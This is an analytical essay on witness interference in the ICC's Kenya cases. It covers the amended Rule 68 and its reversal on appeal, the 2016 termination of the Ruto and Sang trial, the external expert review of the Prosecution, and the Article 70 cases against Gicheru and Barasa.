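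The hearings began with P-0604, who spoke by video link from an undisclosed place in Nairobi with his own lawyer beside him, according to Nation's *ICC witness tells judges he lied against William Ruto*. Three weeks earlier, he had sworn an affidavit saying that parts of his statements to the Prosecution were false. Nation's *Court allows grilling of ‘hostile’ witness* reports that he told the court he had invented a rally in Turbo and meetings at Ruto's home because he hated Ruto.

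Lawyers must normally put neutral questions to a witness they have called. If the judges declare the witness hostile, the lawyers may ask leading questions and challenge the answers, as they would with the other side's witnesses. The Prosecution asked for this ruling on P-0604. Caroline Buisman, for Sang, objected that evasive answers were not enough and that there had to be "a wholesale change of account", according to International Justice Monitor's *Judges Decline to Declare Witness 604 a Hostile Prosecution Witness*. The judges refused at first, then agreed unanimously the following week. By 2 October they had declared all four summoned witnesses hostile. Capital FM's *25th ICC witness in Ruto trial declared hostile* gives their test as "consistent and systematic divergence" from the earlier statement.

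P-0495 answered his summons but refused to meet the Prosecution beforehand. Between 16 and 22 September, he recanted almost everything incriminating he had told investigators, according to a later Prosecution filing.

Defence lawyers argued at the hearings that witnesses had given their original accounts in return for prosecution money. Essa Faal, for Ruto, asked one witness about 267,000 shillings that the Prosecution had paid him in cash. According to The Standard's *Witness*, the witness agreed that this was the "fantastic and wonderful" money that had led him to lie about Ruto. The Prosecution had itself disclosed the payment, but the motive is harder to judge because Faal supplied it in his question and the witness only had to say yes.

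The judges also approved an agreement with P-0604, P-0495 and P-0516. Each received immunity from prosecution for witness interference, but not for perjury, and in return had to tell the court all he knew about such interference. The judges heard this evidence in private. The agreement did not guarantee honesty, as P-0516's contradictory accounts of Gicheru show.

Other witnesses stayed away. The judges ordered P-0727 to appear on 23 March 2015, but he never did, and his lawyer said he had gone into hiding because he feared for his life.

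A summons could bring some witnesses before a camera, but it could not make them repeat what they had told investigators. Even if the Prosecution convinced the judges that P-0495 was lying when he said that certain meetings had never happened, they would still have no reliable testimony from him about those meetings. International Justice Monitor reported that Eboe-Osuji asked the Prosecution what it meant to do with the testimony of a witness whose credibility it had attacked so vigorously. Coalition for the ICC's *Prosecution witness setbacks continue in Ruto/Sang trial* (2014) had already noted in mid-September that the Prosecution wanted to use reluctant witnesses' earlier statements if they failed to appear.

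### How Rule 68 changed

Article 69(2) of the Rome Statute requires witnesses to testify in person unless the treaty or the court's rules provide otherwise. This requirement, known as the principle of orality, lets the judges watch the witness answer and lets the accused challenge the answers. Rule 68 sets out when judges may accept an earlier recorded statement instead. On 27 November 2013, eleven weeks after the trial opened, the Assembly of States Parties replaced Rule 68 with a much broader version.

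| Situation | Old Rule 68 | Amended Rule 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness is absent, but both sides could question the witness during the recording | Judges may admit the statement | Judges may admit it |
| Witness is absent, and only one side's investigators asked the questions | No admission | Judges may admit it in some cases, including death, unavailability or improper interference |
| Witness is present, does not object and answers questions | Judges may admit the statement | Judges may admit it |
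| Witness is present but disowns the statement | No admission | Judges may admit it after improper interference |

To admit a statement because of interference, the judges must be satisfied on five points:

- The witness failed to appear, or appeared but failed to give evidence on an important part of the statement.
- Improper interference materially influenced that failure.
- The side that wants the statement made reasonable efforts, where appropriate, to obtain the evidence from the witness in person.
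- Admitting the statement best serves the interests of justice.
- The statement has sufficient signs of reliability.

Interference can concern a witness's economic interests as well as physical safety, so a bribe may count. The rule does not require proof that the accused was involved. But judges may treat the fact that a statement describes the accused's own acts and conduct as a reason not to admit it, and this is the kind of evidence that insiders supply.

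### The assurances Kenya says it received

The amendment was officially meant to shorten trials. Kenya, whose deputy president was then on trial, suspected that the change would hurt it. It later told the Assembly that senior court officials and several delegations had promised that the amended rule would not affect the pending Kenyan cases. The African Union reported that several of its members remembered such an assurance from the Prosecutor or another official. It also cited statements that Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had made on the day of the vote, saying they understood that the rule would not apply retroactively.

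Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda denied giving Kenya any undertaking and argued that a court official's promise could not change the rule's meaning. In *The Prosecutor v. William Samoei Ruto and Joshua Arap Sang* (2016), the ICC's appeals judges found no specific evidence of an explicit promise. Neither the rule nor the resolution that adopted it exempted any case, and the judges would not treat other states' silence as agreement with the three African governments.

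The states did, however, change the resolution during the last month of negotiations. The draft of 24 October 2013 did not mention retroactivity, but the adopted text emphasised Article 51(4) of the Rome Statute, which forbids applying amended rules "retroactively to the detriment of" a person under investigation or on trial. Kenya may have taken this as protection for its cases, while other states may have seen only a reminder of the existing law. No public record shows who said what in private. Ruto and Sang did not need the alleged promise, because Article 51(4) was enough.

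### Five statements admitted

On 29 April 2015 the Prosecution asked the trial judges to admit the earlier statements of 16 witnesses as proof of what they described. On 19 August the judges admitted five and refused eleven. Four of the five witnesses had testified under summons and recanted, in whole or in part, according to International Justice Monitor's *ICC Admits Statements of Five Witnesses as Evidence Against Ruto and Sang*. The fifth had never appeared, and neither Kenya nor another country could trace him. Most of the other eleven witnesses had not come to court. One had testified, but the judges saw no evidence that anyone had interfered with him.

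The majority, Judges Herrera Carbuccia and Fremr, applied the amended Rule 68. They accepted that the four recanting witnesses, who included P-0495 and P-0516, had been targets of interference, in some cases through offers of money. They admitted the missing witness's statement under the separate provision on unavailable witnesses. Large parts of their reasoning remain secret. They stressed that admitting a statement did not mean believing it, since they would decide its weight at the end of the trial.

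The majority thought that the amendment caused the accused no unlawful detriment. They said the rule was neutral because either side could use it, and that the Prosecution was not trying to take away anything the judges had already granted to the defence.

Eboe-Osuji (2015), in *Partly Concurring Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, reached nearly the same result through different reasoning. He argued that "testimony" in Rule 68 means evidence under oath, and that these witnesses had only signed statements for investigators. He relied instead on Article 69(3), which lets judges ask for all the evidence they consider necessary to determine the truth. He considered this justified because so many people, including Kenyan politicians, community leaders and anonymous bloggers, had helped to create an intimidating climate for witnesses. For the recanting witnesses, he would have used only the passages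 that lawyers had questioned them about in court.

His opinion also revealed that Ruto's own lawyers had heard reports of interference. On 21 September 2013 Karim Khan wrote to a Kenyan lawyer who was allegedly posing as a member of the defence team and asking prosecution witnesses not to testify. Khan said that he had not verified the reports, that the man had no connection with the team, and that any such conduct had to stop. In March 2014 the defence complained to Kenya's police chief that the man was reportedly still interfering with witnesses on both sides, including by giving them money. The letters support both the claim that somebody was approaching witnesses and Ruto's position that his lawyers opposed it, although Eboe-Osuji noted that writing them also helped to protect the defence.

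All three judges refused to look at most of the Prosecution's material on interference. The trial record already contained 21 items on the subject (288 pages), and the Prosecution had attached another 210 (1,669 pages). Eboe-Osuji called this "evidence dumping". Ruto and Sang were on trial for crimes against humanity, not for corrupting witnesses, and the judges did not want to hold a second trial about interference within the first.

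### The reversal

The trial judges allowed Ruto and Sang to appeal on seven issues. On 12 February 2016, five appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision on the first issue, retroactivity, reasoning in three steps.

The appeals judges treated the opening of the trial, on 10 September 2013, as the relevant date. The accused went to trial under known rules on witnesses' earlier statements, and the Assembly of States Parties changed those rules eleven weeks later. The judges therefore found that applying the new rule in the same trial was retroactive.

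They then held that "detriment" covers more than violations of the accused's rights. The tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia had barred only rule changes that prejudiced "the rights of the accused", but Article 51(4) contains no such limit. A change is detrimental if the resulting disadvantage harms the accused's overall position in the proceedings.

Finally, the judges compared the trial under each version of the rule. The old Rule 68 would have kept out all five statements. The amended rule let in incriminating evidence that the defence had no proper chance to challenge. They rejected the argument that questioning the recanting witnesses in court had been enough. Once a witness withdraws an accusation, a defence lawyer has no reason to raise it again just to attack it. At P-0495's hearing, for example, the defence lawyer David Hooper supported the witness's claim that the events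 in his statement had never happened, as International Justice Monitor's *Defense Supports Witness Testimony that Events Never Occurred* (2014) reported.

The reversal covered only the use of the statements as proof of the events they described. Judges could still use statements already on the record to assess a witness's credibility. The appeals judges decided the appeal on one ground and did not rule on the other six issues, including whether the trial judges had applied the right standard of proof to interference. No higher court has therefore confirmed or rejected the findings of interference.

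### Which side had the better argument

The appeals judges were right on the text of the treaty. The majority's claim that the rule was neutral is hard to accept, because by 2015 the Prosecution was the side that needed recanted statements admitted. If a rule only had to be neutral in its wording, states could change almost any rule of evidence in the middle of a trial, and Article 51(4) would protect nobody.

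The result is still uncomfortable because, if the trial judges' findings were correct, interference had partly produced the "overall position" that the appeals judges protected. In November 2013 the accused lost only the benefit of a rule that made a frightened or bribed witness's statement worthless. But no judge had found Ruto or Sang responsible for the interference, and Khan's letters suggested that they were not. Taking a procedural protection from an accused is much easier to justify if he silenced a witness than if his supporters may have done so without him.

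The appeals judges dealt less convincingly with Article 69(3). They dismissed as speculative the Prosecution's argument that the trial judges could have admitted the statements under that article even before the amendment, although Eboe-Osuji had said that he would do so. They had grounds to leave the question undecided, because he was one of three trial judges and the Prosecution had not properly based its alternative request on the article. But they could also have sent the question back to the trial judges. Instead, the trial judges had to assess the Prosecution's case without the five statements, and it remained unclear whether the article could be used to admit such evidence.

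### What the rule can do in later trials

The retroactivity objection does not arise in trials that open after November 2013. In the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, one witness declined to testify when he learned that the judges would give him a pseudonym but would not disguise his face and voice. The judges provisionally admitted his recorded testimony, according to International Justice Monitor's *Recorded Testimony of Witness Who Declined to Testify at Ntaganda Trial Admitted* (2017). The appeals judges considered the provision on interference in a case from the Central African Republic, in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Patrice Edouard Ngaïssona* (2024). The Prosecution also invoked the provision against Gicheru.

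The amended rule reduces the incentive to silence a witness, because the judges may still admit the witness's earlier statement. But the statement is less useful than live testimony. Wilfred Nderitu, the victims' lawyer, supported the Prosecution's attempt to compel the Kenyan witnesses to testify, but expected untested statements to carry less weight, according to Nation's *Hague court to rule on use of testimony of former witnesses* (2015). A recantation weakens a statement further, because the judges then have two incompatible accounts from one person and must decide which one the witness was paid to give.

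While a witness is still willing to talk, prosecutors can record the full interview on video. The recording shows who supplied the details and whether investigators led the witness, which would help to answer a claim like P-0495's that he had merely signed what others wrote. Better still, Article 56 of the Rome Statute allows judges to arrange for testimony to be taken early, with a defence lawyer present, if it may not be available at trial. Even the old Rule 68 would have allowed recorded testimony to be used if both sides had been able to question the witness. In Kenya, though, an early hearing would have meant giving the defence the witnesses' names before the Registry had moved them to safety.

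## Why the Ruto and Sang case ended, and how far interference explains the collapse

The Prosecution closed its case on 10 September 2015. In October, Ruto and Sang asked for their trial to end, arguing that there was no case to answer, meaning that the evidence could not support a conviction and the defence should not have to reply to it. The trial judges knew that the appeal might remove the five earlier statements from the record, so they told both sides to argue on the evidence with and without those statements. The appeals judges excluded the statements in February 2016.

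The Rome Statute does not mention motions of this kind, and nobody had brought one at the ICC before. The trial judges had agreed to hear them and on 3 June 2014 had set the test, which was whether there was enough evidence "on which, if accepted, a reasonable Trial Chamber could convict the accused". The words "if accepted" favour the Prosecution, because judges at this stage generally assume that its witnesses are telling the truth and ask whether their accounts would prove the charges. They disregard a witness only if no reasonable court could believe them.

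On 5 April 2016 the three judges reached three different conclusions. Robert Fremr thought the evidence too weak and would have acquitted both men. Chile Eboe-Osuji agreed that it was weak, but thought that interference made an acquittal unjust. Olga Herrera Carbuccia would have continued the trial. Fremr and Eboe-Osuji could agree only to end the case, vacate the charges and leave the Prosecution free to bring them again.

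### What Fremr found missing

Fremr wrote the only full review of the evidence in the majority's reasons, which the ICC published with redactions. The charges depended on what prosecutors called the Network, an organisation that had allegedly planned to drive Kikuyu, Kisii and Kamba people out of the Rift Valley. Prosecutors tried to prove that the Network existed with evidence of planning meetings at Ruto's house, training of Kalenjin youths, firearms purchases, similarities between the attacks, and a cleansing ceremony afterwards. Fremr found the evidence insufficient on every point.

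Some of the evidence was weak, including the testimony about a ceremony in Nabkoi Forest in May 2008. P-0800 testified that about 3,000 people had gathered there, that a man sent by Ruto had thanked the young men, and that each person had received 300 shillings. Judge Fremr found P-0800 impossible to believe. He added that such a large, open event could hardly have gone unnoticed, because human rights investigators were studying the violence at the time and there was a large police camp in the same forest. Even if the ceremony took place, he wrote, supporting it might have been a way to condemn the attacks.

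Another ICC judge later accepted P-0800's account of bribery in the Gicheru case, though under a lower standard of proof. Both judges may be right, since P-0800 could have invented the ceremony and still told the truth about the bribery.

Fremr was struck by the lack of recordings. Journalists had covered the election rallies heavily, yet the only evidence that Ruto or Sang had called for violent evictions came from witnesses. The Prosecution had no recordings of the broadcasts for which Sang was on trial, and his exact words were even more important because some witnesses said he had used coded language. Fremr also doubted that a plan could have reached thousands of attackers without the press hearing of it, especially since some who said they had heard the speeches supported the rival party and had strong reason to report them.

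Prosecutors argued that violence on this scale must have been centrally directed. The Waki Commission had found planning by politicians and businessmen, but Fremr pointed out that it had not found that this planning took place at the provincial or even the district level. Local elders and politicians could have organised attacks separately. He saw no evidence of a central system for distributing weapons or food, and there was clear evidence that Ruto had publicly called for the violence to stop. Prosecutors replied that Ruto had said the opposite in private. Fremr asked how the thousands of attackers who had not attended the alleged private meetings could have known to ignore Ruto's public statements.

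He also considered whether the facts could support a lesser form of responsibility. The evidence about Ruto's speeches came closest. A reasonable court could have found that Ruto denigrated Kikuyu at public events and said he wanted them out of the Rift Valley, but not that he asked anyone to commit a crime or that the people who later committed crimes were acting on his words.

The loss of witnesses led directly to two gaps in the evidence. Prosecutors alleged that the Network ran "Nandi Tribunals" to punish Kalenjin who refused to join in. The allegation had rested on P-0397, P-0516 and P-0604, whose statements were no longer in evidence. Only the testimony of P-0658 remained, and he said armed men had forced him to join an attack and that he had bribed his way out within an hour. The main evidence about Sang's broadcasts had been the statement of P-0789, who disowned it under oath in January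 2015.

### What Eboe-Osuji could not know

Eboe-Osuji adopted Fremr's review of the evidence and said it would normally lead to an acquittal. But an acquittal at this stage assumes that prosecutors were free to investigate and witnesses were free to speak. He wrote that "because of the tainted process" he was "unable to say" whether the case was weak because no better evidence existed, or because the Prosecution had done what it could under interference and political intimidation.

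He first relied on direct interference, which the trial judges had found in August 2015 with at least four witnesses. He considered the 21 items on interference already in the trial record enough to establish a pattern, and the 210 items that the judges had earlier declined to examine as additional support. He thought the full extent of the interference might never be known.

His second ground was pressure from Kenyan politicians, community leaders and the government. He considered it enough that their conduct was reasonably likely to intimidate witnesses, regardless of whether they had meant to do so or whether campaigning to leave the court was lawful. Activists who wanted convictions had also tried to bully the judges, but they had no government behind them, and he considered their campaign much less likely to affect witnesses. At the start of the trial, five witnesses had told prosecutors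 that they were unwilling to testify, at least for the moment. The number who had withdrawn or broken off contact later rose to nine, and eight of them never appeared.

Eboe-Osuji stated that no evidence showed Ruto or Sang instructing or encouraging anyone to interfere with witnesses, and the Prosecution acknowledged this. He said that if such evidence had existed, the judges might have inferred that the accused knew there was a case to answer, or even knew they were guilty. Without it, the interference counted neither for nor against them.

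He would therefore have declared a mistrial, which ends a trial without a verdict and allows a new one. He based this power on the judges' duty under Article 64(2) to ensure a fair trial, which he said they owed to the Prosecution as well as the defence. He also drew on American and English law, which allows courts to order a new trial when a jury fails to agree, for instance, even though the accused has done nothing wrong.

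### The dissent

International Justice Monitor's *Dissenting Judge Said Majority Did Not Stick to Earlier Decision* reported that Herrera Carbuccia, dissenting, thought the majority should have applied the test set in June 2014. Nation's *ICC terminates case against DP Ruto and journalist Sang* reported that she did not think the Prosecution's case had broken down. She also objected that the majority had given insufficient reasons, because its two members had written separately.

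Her objection has some force. Fremr wrote that he had kept to the 2014 test, but much of his review concerns what he found plausible, such as whether a ceremony would have attracted attention or whether the press would have heard about a plan. Under a test that takes evidence as true, those questions mostly belong at the end of a trial. He replied that the outcome would have been the same under a stricter or looser approach, and that judges should not prolong a trial for years when there is no real prospect of a conviction. Eboe-Osuji went further and argued that ICC judges may always assess credibility at the halfway stage, because they have no jury whose role they could usurp.

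### Why the judges did not acquit

Fremr agreed that there had been a "disturbing level" of interference and improper political meddling, but he did not think that this made the trial void, so he did not adopt the idea of a mistrial. He would have preferred to acquit, but joined Eboe-Osuji's result because the accused had profited from the interference, even though nobody had shown that they took part in it. He wrote that in a less hostile climate the Prosecution might have found other evidence, possibly including evidence that the men were innocent.

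Article 20 of the Rome Statute forbids the court to try people again for conduct of which it has acquitted them. Because the judges vacated the charges instead of acquitting Ruto and Sang, the two men were left presumed innocent but without that protection. There is no time limit for prosecuting the crimes, but pre-trial judges would have to confirm any new charges.

Ruto and Bensouda both overstated what the judges had decided. According to Nation's *I forgive you, DP William Ruto tells civil society, ICC witnesses*, Ruto said the case had ended mainly because he was innocent, not because of tampering or politics, but neither judge in the majority had found him innocent. The day after the decision, Bensouda said the judges had endorsed her position that interference had severely undermined the case. Eboe-Osuji largely had, but Fremr thought the effect was too small to invalidate the trial.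 Justice in Conflict's *A Missed Trial or a Mistrial?* (2016) pointed out that the accused got the end of their trial for reasons they could not possibly agree with.

In *The Ruto Trial Chamber Invents the Mistrial Without Prejudice*, published in Opinio Juris, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller attacked the decision to declare a mistrial. He accepted that no reasonable court could have convicted on this evidence, and he thought the allegations of intimidation were well founded. But the judges had ruled in June 2014 that a successful motion would lead to acquittal, and they had never mentioned a mistrial or invited the parties to argue about one. Fremr repeated the June 2014 rule in his reasons before agreeing to a different result. He also remarked that Article 20 was stricter than many modern national laws, and Heller answered that judges must apply the treaty as states wrote it.

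Heller also objected that Ruto and Sang were being penalised for what other people had done. Witnesses are sometimes murdered in American organised crime cases, he noted, and judges there do not give the prosecution a second chance unless something connects the defendant to the murder. Eboe-Osuji had cited no American case in which a judge declared a mistrial, over the defendant's objection, because of the conduct of third parties. Heller found the reliance on political pressure even harder to defend, especially in the case of Sang, who was not a member of the government. He argued that any government whose officials are on trial will campaign against the court, so the same reasoning could deny almost every such official an acquittal.

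A reader comment below Heller's article quoted the law professor William Schabas, who pointed out that Article 84 allows a convicted person to reopen a case when new evidence appears but gives prosecutors no equivalent after an acquittal. If the judges had discovered the interference a month after acquitting Ruto, they could have done nothing about it. The outcome was also anomalous in practice, because if the defence had announced that it would call no evidence, the judges would have had to give a verdict on the Prosecution's evidence alone, which on Fremr's reading would have been an acquittal.

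The Standard reported that nine independent experts who later reviewed the whole court found it inconsistent to leave open the possibility of new charges when there is no case to answer or when a prosecutor withdraws charges. The point about withdrawn charges applies to Kenyatta, against whom Bensouda could also have brought a new case.

The best reply is that the reason for making an acquittal final is much weaker if other people have spoiled the prosecution's case. The rule against a second trial gives the prosecution one fair opportunity to prove its case, and then protects the accused for good. Article 20 applies after an acquittal but does not say when judges must acquit. Eboe-Osuji added that a powerful man's supporters can bribe witnesses without being asked, so a court that always acquitted unless it could trace the bribes to the accused would reward them for not involving him.

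Heller has the stronger argument on procedure. The judges should have told the parties that they were considering a new remedy and heard them on it. On substance, the reply is stronger than he allowed, at least for direct bribery and threats, but it is weak for political hostility, which is nearly always present when a leader is on trial. The order also had no time limit, so two men whom nobody had connected with the interference could be prosecuted again on the same charges at any time in their lives. The judges could have allowed several years for new evidence and then made the result final.

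The court has not regularly used this remedy. On 15 January 2019, two judges found that the former Ivorian president Laurent Gbagbo and his ally Charles Blé Goudé had no case to answer and acquitted both men of all charges, according to the ICC (2021). Herrera Carbuccia dissented, as she had in the Ruto and Sang case.

The victims' lawyer, Wilfred Nderitu, welcomed the judges' decision to discharge Ruto and Sang rather than acquit them, Mwananchi reported. But Judge Fremr saw no basis for ordering reparations without a conviction. Judge Eboe-Osuji disagreed and wanted to hear argument on whether Kenya owed the victims compensation, because it had failed to protect them and had then campaigned against the trial. Both judges stressed that nobody disputed that the violence had happened.

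### What the external experts found

Bensouda commissioned three outside experts to examine how her office had handled the Kenya cases. Brenda Hollis had been a prosecutor at the Sierra Leone tribunal, Robert Reid was chief of operations at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and Dior Fall had been a senior lawyer at the Rwanda tribunal. They reported in February 2018, and Bensouda published a summary on 26 November 2019. According to *Experts throw Ocampo under the bus for collapse of Kenya cases* (Makokha, 2019), the summary was five pages long and another 90 pages remained confidential.

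The experts mainly criticised Luis Moreno Ocampo for choosing the suspects first. According to passages quoted by International Justice Monitor, his approach forced staff "to try to fit the evidence into cases against pre-determined targets". The experts also thought that he had set deadlines for reasons other than sound prosecution, and that the office had therefore asked for permission to investigate, selected charges and gone to the confirmation hearings too early. They described him as autocratic and said that he treated doubts about the evidence as disloyalty, while other senior staff did little to protect the people who raised them.

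The experts found that the witnesses had credibility problems from the beginning and that prosecutors had built cases on one insider or a few, whose accounts they could not independently verify. They also criticised the decision to delay investigations inside Kenya until after the confirmation hearings. By the time investigators arrived, public support for the court was falling and people were following its staff, which endangered anyone the staff met.

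The experts said the office had made mistakes, including underestimating the danger to witnesses, and did not treat interference as an excuse for them. They described a pervasive and successful campaign of interference, which they attributed to the suspects and accused themselves. No judge has found the suspects and accused responsible for such a campaign, and Eboe-Osuji had seen no evidence that Ruto or Sang was. Readers cannot tell what the experts based their conclusion on without the confidential pages.

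They thought that without interference, it was "very possible" that the Prosecution would have succeeded against Ruto, but "much less likely" that it would have succeeded in the other cases.

These experienced prosecutors could read the office's internal files, which makes their view of the missing evidence more valuable than an outsider's. But they interviewed only 30 current and former court staff, many of whom had reason to blame a prosecutor who had left. Tollo (2019) reported in *Cover-up fears in the collapse of Kenya ICC cases* that they had not spoken to Moreno Ocampo, to defence lawyers for Kenyatta and Sang, or to Fergal Gaynor, the victims' lawyer in the Kenyatta case, who had offered to help.

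Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert had made a similar criticism in 2013, when she was one of the judges preparing the Kenyatta trial. She faulted the Prosecution for failing to investigate properly before it brought the charges, and wrote of "grave problems in the Prosecution's system of evidence review" and poor oversight by senior staff. Her opinion is valuable because she wrote it before the case collapsed, when nobody yet needed to explain its failure.

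### The answers of prosecutors, defence and victims

Moreno Ocampo protested that the experts had condemned him without a hearing. He denied choosing targets in advance. He said that his investigators had proposed the suspects and that an executive committee, which included his then deputy, Bensouda, had approved them. The office had followed a published policy from 2003 of prosecuting the people most responsible. He thought the experts should have concentrated on Kenya's interference with witnesses.

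His account of the procedure may be accurate and still not answer the criticism, because a committee can also approve a list of suspects too early. The policy of pursuing senior figures did not require the office to name them before it had evidence that would hold up at trial.

Bensouda accepted what she called the essential thrust of the review, but said the record might not fully support some findings. In *Statement of the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, on external expert review*, she maintained that interference and poor cooperation had also contributed, and said her office had already made most of the recommended changes. One change put a senior trial lawyer in charge of each case, replacing teams that decided by consensus. International Justice Monitor was sceptical, because the judges who acquitted Gbagbo had again faulted the Prosecution for not following the evidence. Bensouda had been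 deputy prosecutor for eight years before she took over in 2012, so the review of her predecessor's decisions was partly a review of her own office's leadership.

Defence lawyers went much further than the experts. Kenyatta's lawyer, Steven Kay, said that the case against his client had rested on "hearsay, rumour and gossip" and on witnesses who prosecutors knew, or should have known, were liars. He took the experts' view of the other cases as an admission that the Kenyatta case would have failed anyway. Sang's lawyer, Joseph Kigen-Katwa, told Tollo that the experts had concentrated on the witnesses who stayed away and ignored the 29 who testified. The judges had found some of those 29 deceitful or willing to lie for personal gain.

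Ruto's lawyer, Karim Khan, alleged that someone had manufactured the evidence, and his main suspect was P-025, a witness whom the Prosecution had withdrawn. *ICC Prosecutors Withdraw Key Witness* reports Khan's claim that P-025 had paid and looked after two other witnesses against Ruto, and that five more had come to the case through him. Khan called him "the master chef" of cooked evidence. No judge has found that such a scheme existed. But if seven witnesses reached prosecutors through one man, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even if none of them lied.

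Kenya's government preferred this explanation. In December 2019, its delegation told the Assembly of States Parties that the review had confirmed Kenya's view of how prosecutors gathered evidence and identified suspects. But the same experts had also found that Kenya refused requests for help and either allowed or took part in obstruction.

The victims' lawyers blamed both the Prosecution and the Kenyan government. In August 2015, as The Standard's *ICC Victims' lawyer now goes for Prosecutor's jugular* reported, Gaynor filed 49 pages accusing the Prosecution of failing to investigate effectively and of making too little use of its powers against Kenya's non-cooperation and against people who bribed or threatened witnesses. The Prosecution dismissed his concerns as speculative. He told Tollo that the experts had since proved him right. His team had met more than 700 victims of the attacks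 in the Kenyatta case, and he said they were overwhelmingly angry that the court had not dealt with the government's well-resourced effort to frustrate it.

### Why interference hides its own effect

The trial judges found that people interfered with at least four witnesses, but their findings do not show what those witnesses would have said without interference. Fremr's review shows that the evidence in the record was inadequate, but not what was missing from it. The defence exposed some witnesses as liars, which does not prove that the others lied. Only the experts tried to say what would have happened without interference, and most of their reasoning is secret.

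The effect of interference would be hard to measure even without secrecy. When a witness takes money and disappears, nobody can say whether their testimony would have survived cross-examination. When a witness recants, interference may have destroyed good evidence or removed a false account that the Prosecution should never have had. Either way, the court sees an unreliable witness and a weak case.

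The bribe does not show which account was true, because false testimony can also threaten a defendant. A supporter convinced that Ruto was innocent might still have paid a lying witness to withdraw. That would be a crime under Article 70 even though the testimony was false.

Recruiters also had more reason to pay a witness who could describe a meeting with Ruto than one who had seen a burning house. If they chose well, the witnesses who remained would have been the least informed, and the case would have looked weaker than the one prosecutors started with. Other people may have stayed silent from the beginning. Bensouda said that some had told her staff they were too afraid to testify. They are not included in her count of 17 witnesses who agreed to testify and then withdrew.

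Interference can also become an excuse, because a prosecutor can attribute any gap in a case to witnesses who never came forward, and nobody can prove otherwise. Problems that interference is unlikely to have caused are therefore more useful to examine. One is any gap in the evidence about a 2007 radio broadcast, since bribing an insider in 2013 did not erase the recording. Another is the prosecutors' failure to check an insider's account before they relied on it, which threats against witnesses do not explain.

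### How much it explains in each case

Of the Kenya cases, those against Kosgey and Ali are the ones whose failure interference explains least. Pre-trial judges rejected the charges against both men in January 2012, based on evidence the prosecutors had chosen to present and under a lower standard than a trial requires. Some pressure on witnesses had begun by then, but nobody has publicly identified testimony that would have changed either result.

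The Kenyatta case probably collapsed mainly because the evidence was weak. The Prosecution lost some witnesses to fear or alleged bribery, but others had proved unreliable, and without Kenya's records it had no good way to strengthen the case. Van den Wyngaert's criticism and the experts' assessment suggest that the charges were already weak before most of the known interference took place.

Interference explains much more of the collapse of the case against Ruto than of the case against Sang. Judges found it proven for several important witnesses, and Fremr's reasons show that allegations failed because those witnesses' statements were no longer available. Without interference, the trial of Ruto might well have continued to the defence case instead of ending in April 2016. Sang's trial might also have continued, since he benefited when P-0789 recanted, but the missing recordings would have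 remained a serious problem.

A conviction would have required much more. The judges would have had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that insiders who later recanted had told the truth the first time. Several of the lost witnesses shared contacts, and many of the alleged meetings had no independent record. The experts' "very possible" seems about right for Ruto, if it means that the Prosecution had a real chance of winning rather than a probable win.

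## The prosecutions for corrupting witnesses

The judges in the Ruto and Sang case had refused to try allegations of witness interference as part of that case. Anyone who had bribed or threatened witnesses would have to be charged separately under Article 70 of the Rome Statute. The ICC sought three Kenyans on such charges but tried only one, Paul Gicheru, who died while the judge was considering her verdict.

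### What Article 70 punishes

Article 70(1)(c) makes it a crime to corruptly influence a witness, obstruct testimony, retaliate against a witness for testifying, or tamper with evidence. The Kenya charges all concern corrupt influence. In the decision that sent Gicheru to trial, Judge Reine Alapini-Gansou set out what prosecutors must prove. She relied largely on the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whom the court had convicted of corrupting his defence witnesses.

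Almost any conduct can qualify, including a bribe, gift, promise, pressure, threat or assault, if it could affect testimony or the offender expects it to. Anyone can commit the offence, including people who have no role in the case.

The word "corruptly" separates this conduct from lawful dealings with witnesses. The court's rules allow both sides to meet witnesses, and some payments to them are proper. Judges therefore look at why someone paid a witness and whether the payer followed the court's guidelines. Prosecutors must also prove that the accused knew what he was doing and meant to do it. They need not prove that he wanted to damage the court, because the law treats deliberate tampering with evidence as harmful in itself.

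"Witness" has a wider meaning in the rule against corrupting witnesses than in the rule against perjury, which covers only people who testify before the court. A narrower definition would leave potential witnesses unprotected when they are easiest to silence, before either side has put them on a witness list.

Alapini-Gansou called the offence a "conduct crime, not a result crime", so even the approaches to P-0613, who refused the money, became one of the eight counts against Gicheru. Prosecutors therefore do not have to show that a bribe changed the evidence, which would be almost impossible because they would first have to prove what the witness would have said without it.

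The maximum prison sentence for corrupting a witness is five years, much shorter than the 30 years or life that the Rome Statute allows for the crimes Ruto was charged with, so a loyal supporter might well think that protecting him was worth the risk.

In 2016 the ICC's judges adopted a simpler procedure for these cases. One judge, rather than three, decides whether to confirm the charges. No hearing is required at that stage, and one judge also conducts the trial. The court's office for defence lawyers challenged the new rule when Alapini-Gansou applied it to Gicheru, but the appeals judges upheld her decision in March 2021. Neither side could appeal against the confirmation of charges, according to the International Criminal Court's *Paul Gicheru case* (2021).

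### Walter Barasa

An ICC judge issued the first warrant for witness interference in the Kenya cases on 2 August 2013 and made it public on 2 October, three weeks after the Ruto and Sang trial opened. It named Walter Barasa, a journalist who had worked as an intermediary for the Prosecution. The ICC lists three counts against him for corruptly influencing, or trying to corruptly influence, three witnesses.

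Under Kenya's International Crimes Act, the interior minister passes an ICC arrest request to the High Court, which can issue a Kenyan arrest warrant. After the arrest, a judge decides whether the suspect is eligible for surrender. Barasa has fought the process at the warrant stage, and his case has never reached the decision on surrender.

Barasa petitioned the High Court within a week of the announcement, and on 11 October a judge ordered the police to protect him from arrest while the case continued. On 31 January 2014, Judge Richard Mwongo rejected almost all of his arguments in *Barasa v Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Interior and National Co-Ordination*. Mwongo held that Kenya had adopted the relevant parts of the Rome Statute into its own law, and that a suspect has no right to a hearing before arrest. He also held that the ICC did not have to consult Kenya before taking the case,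 even though Kenyan courts could have tried Barasa.

Mwongo finally ordered Barasa's arrest on 14 May, but the Court of Appeal suspended the order fifteen days later. According to International Justice Monitor's *Kenyan Court of Appeal Suspends Arrest Warrant Against Barasa*, none of the government's lawyers opposed the suspension. A deputy director of public prosecutions and the victims' lawyer asked the judges to make Barasa stay in Kenya and promise to obey the court, but the judges mentioned neither condition in their ruling.

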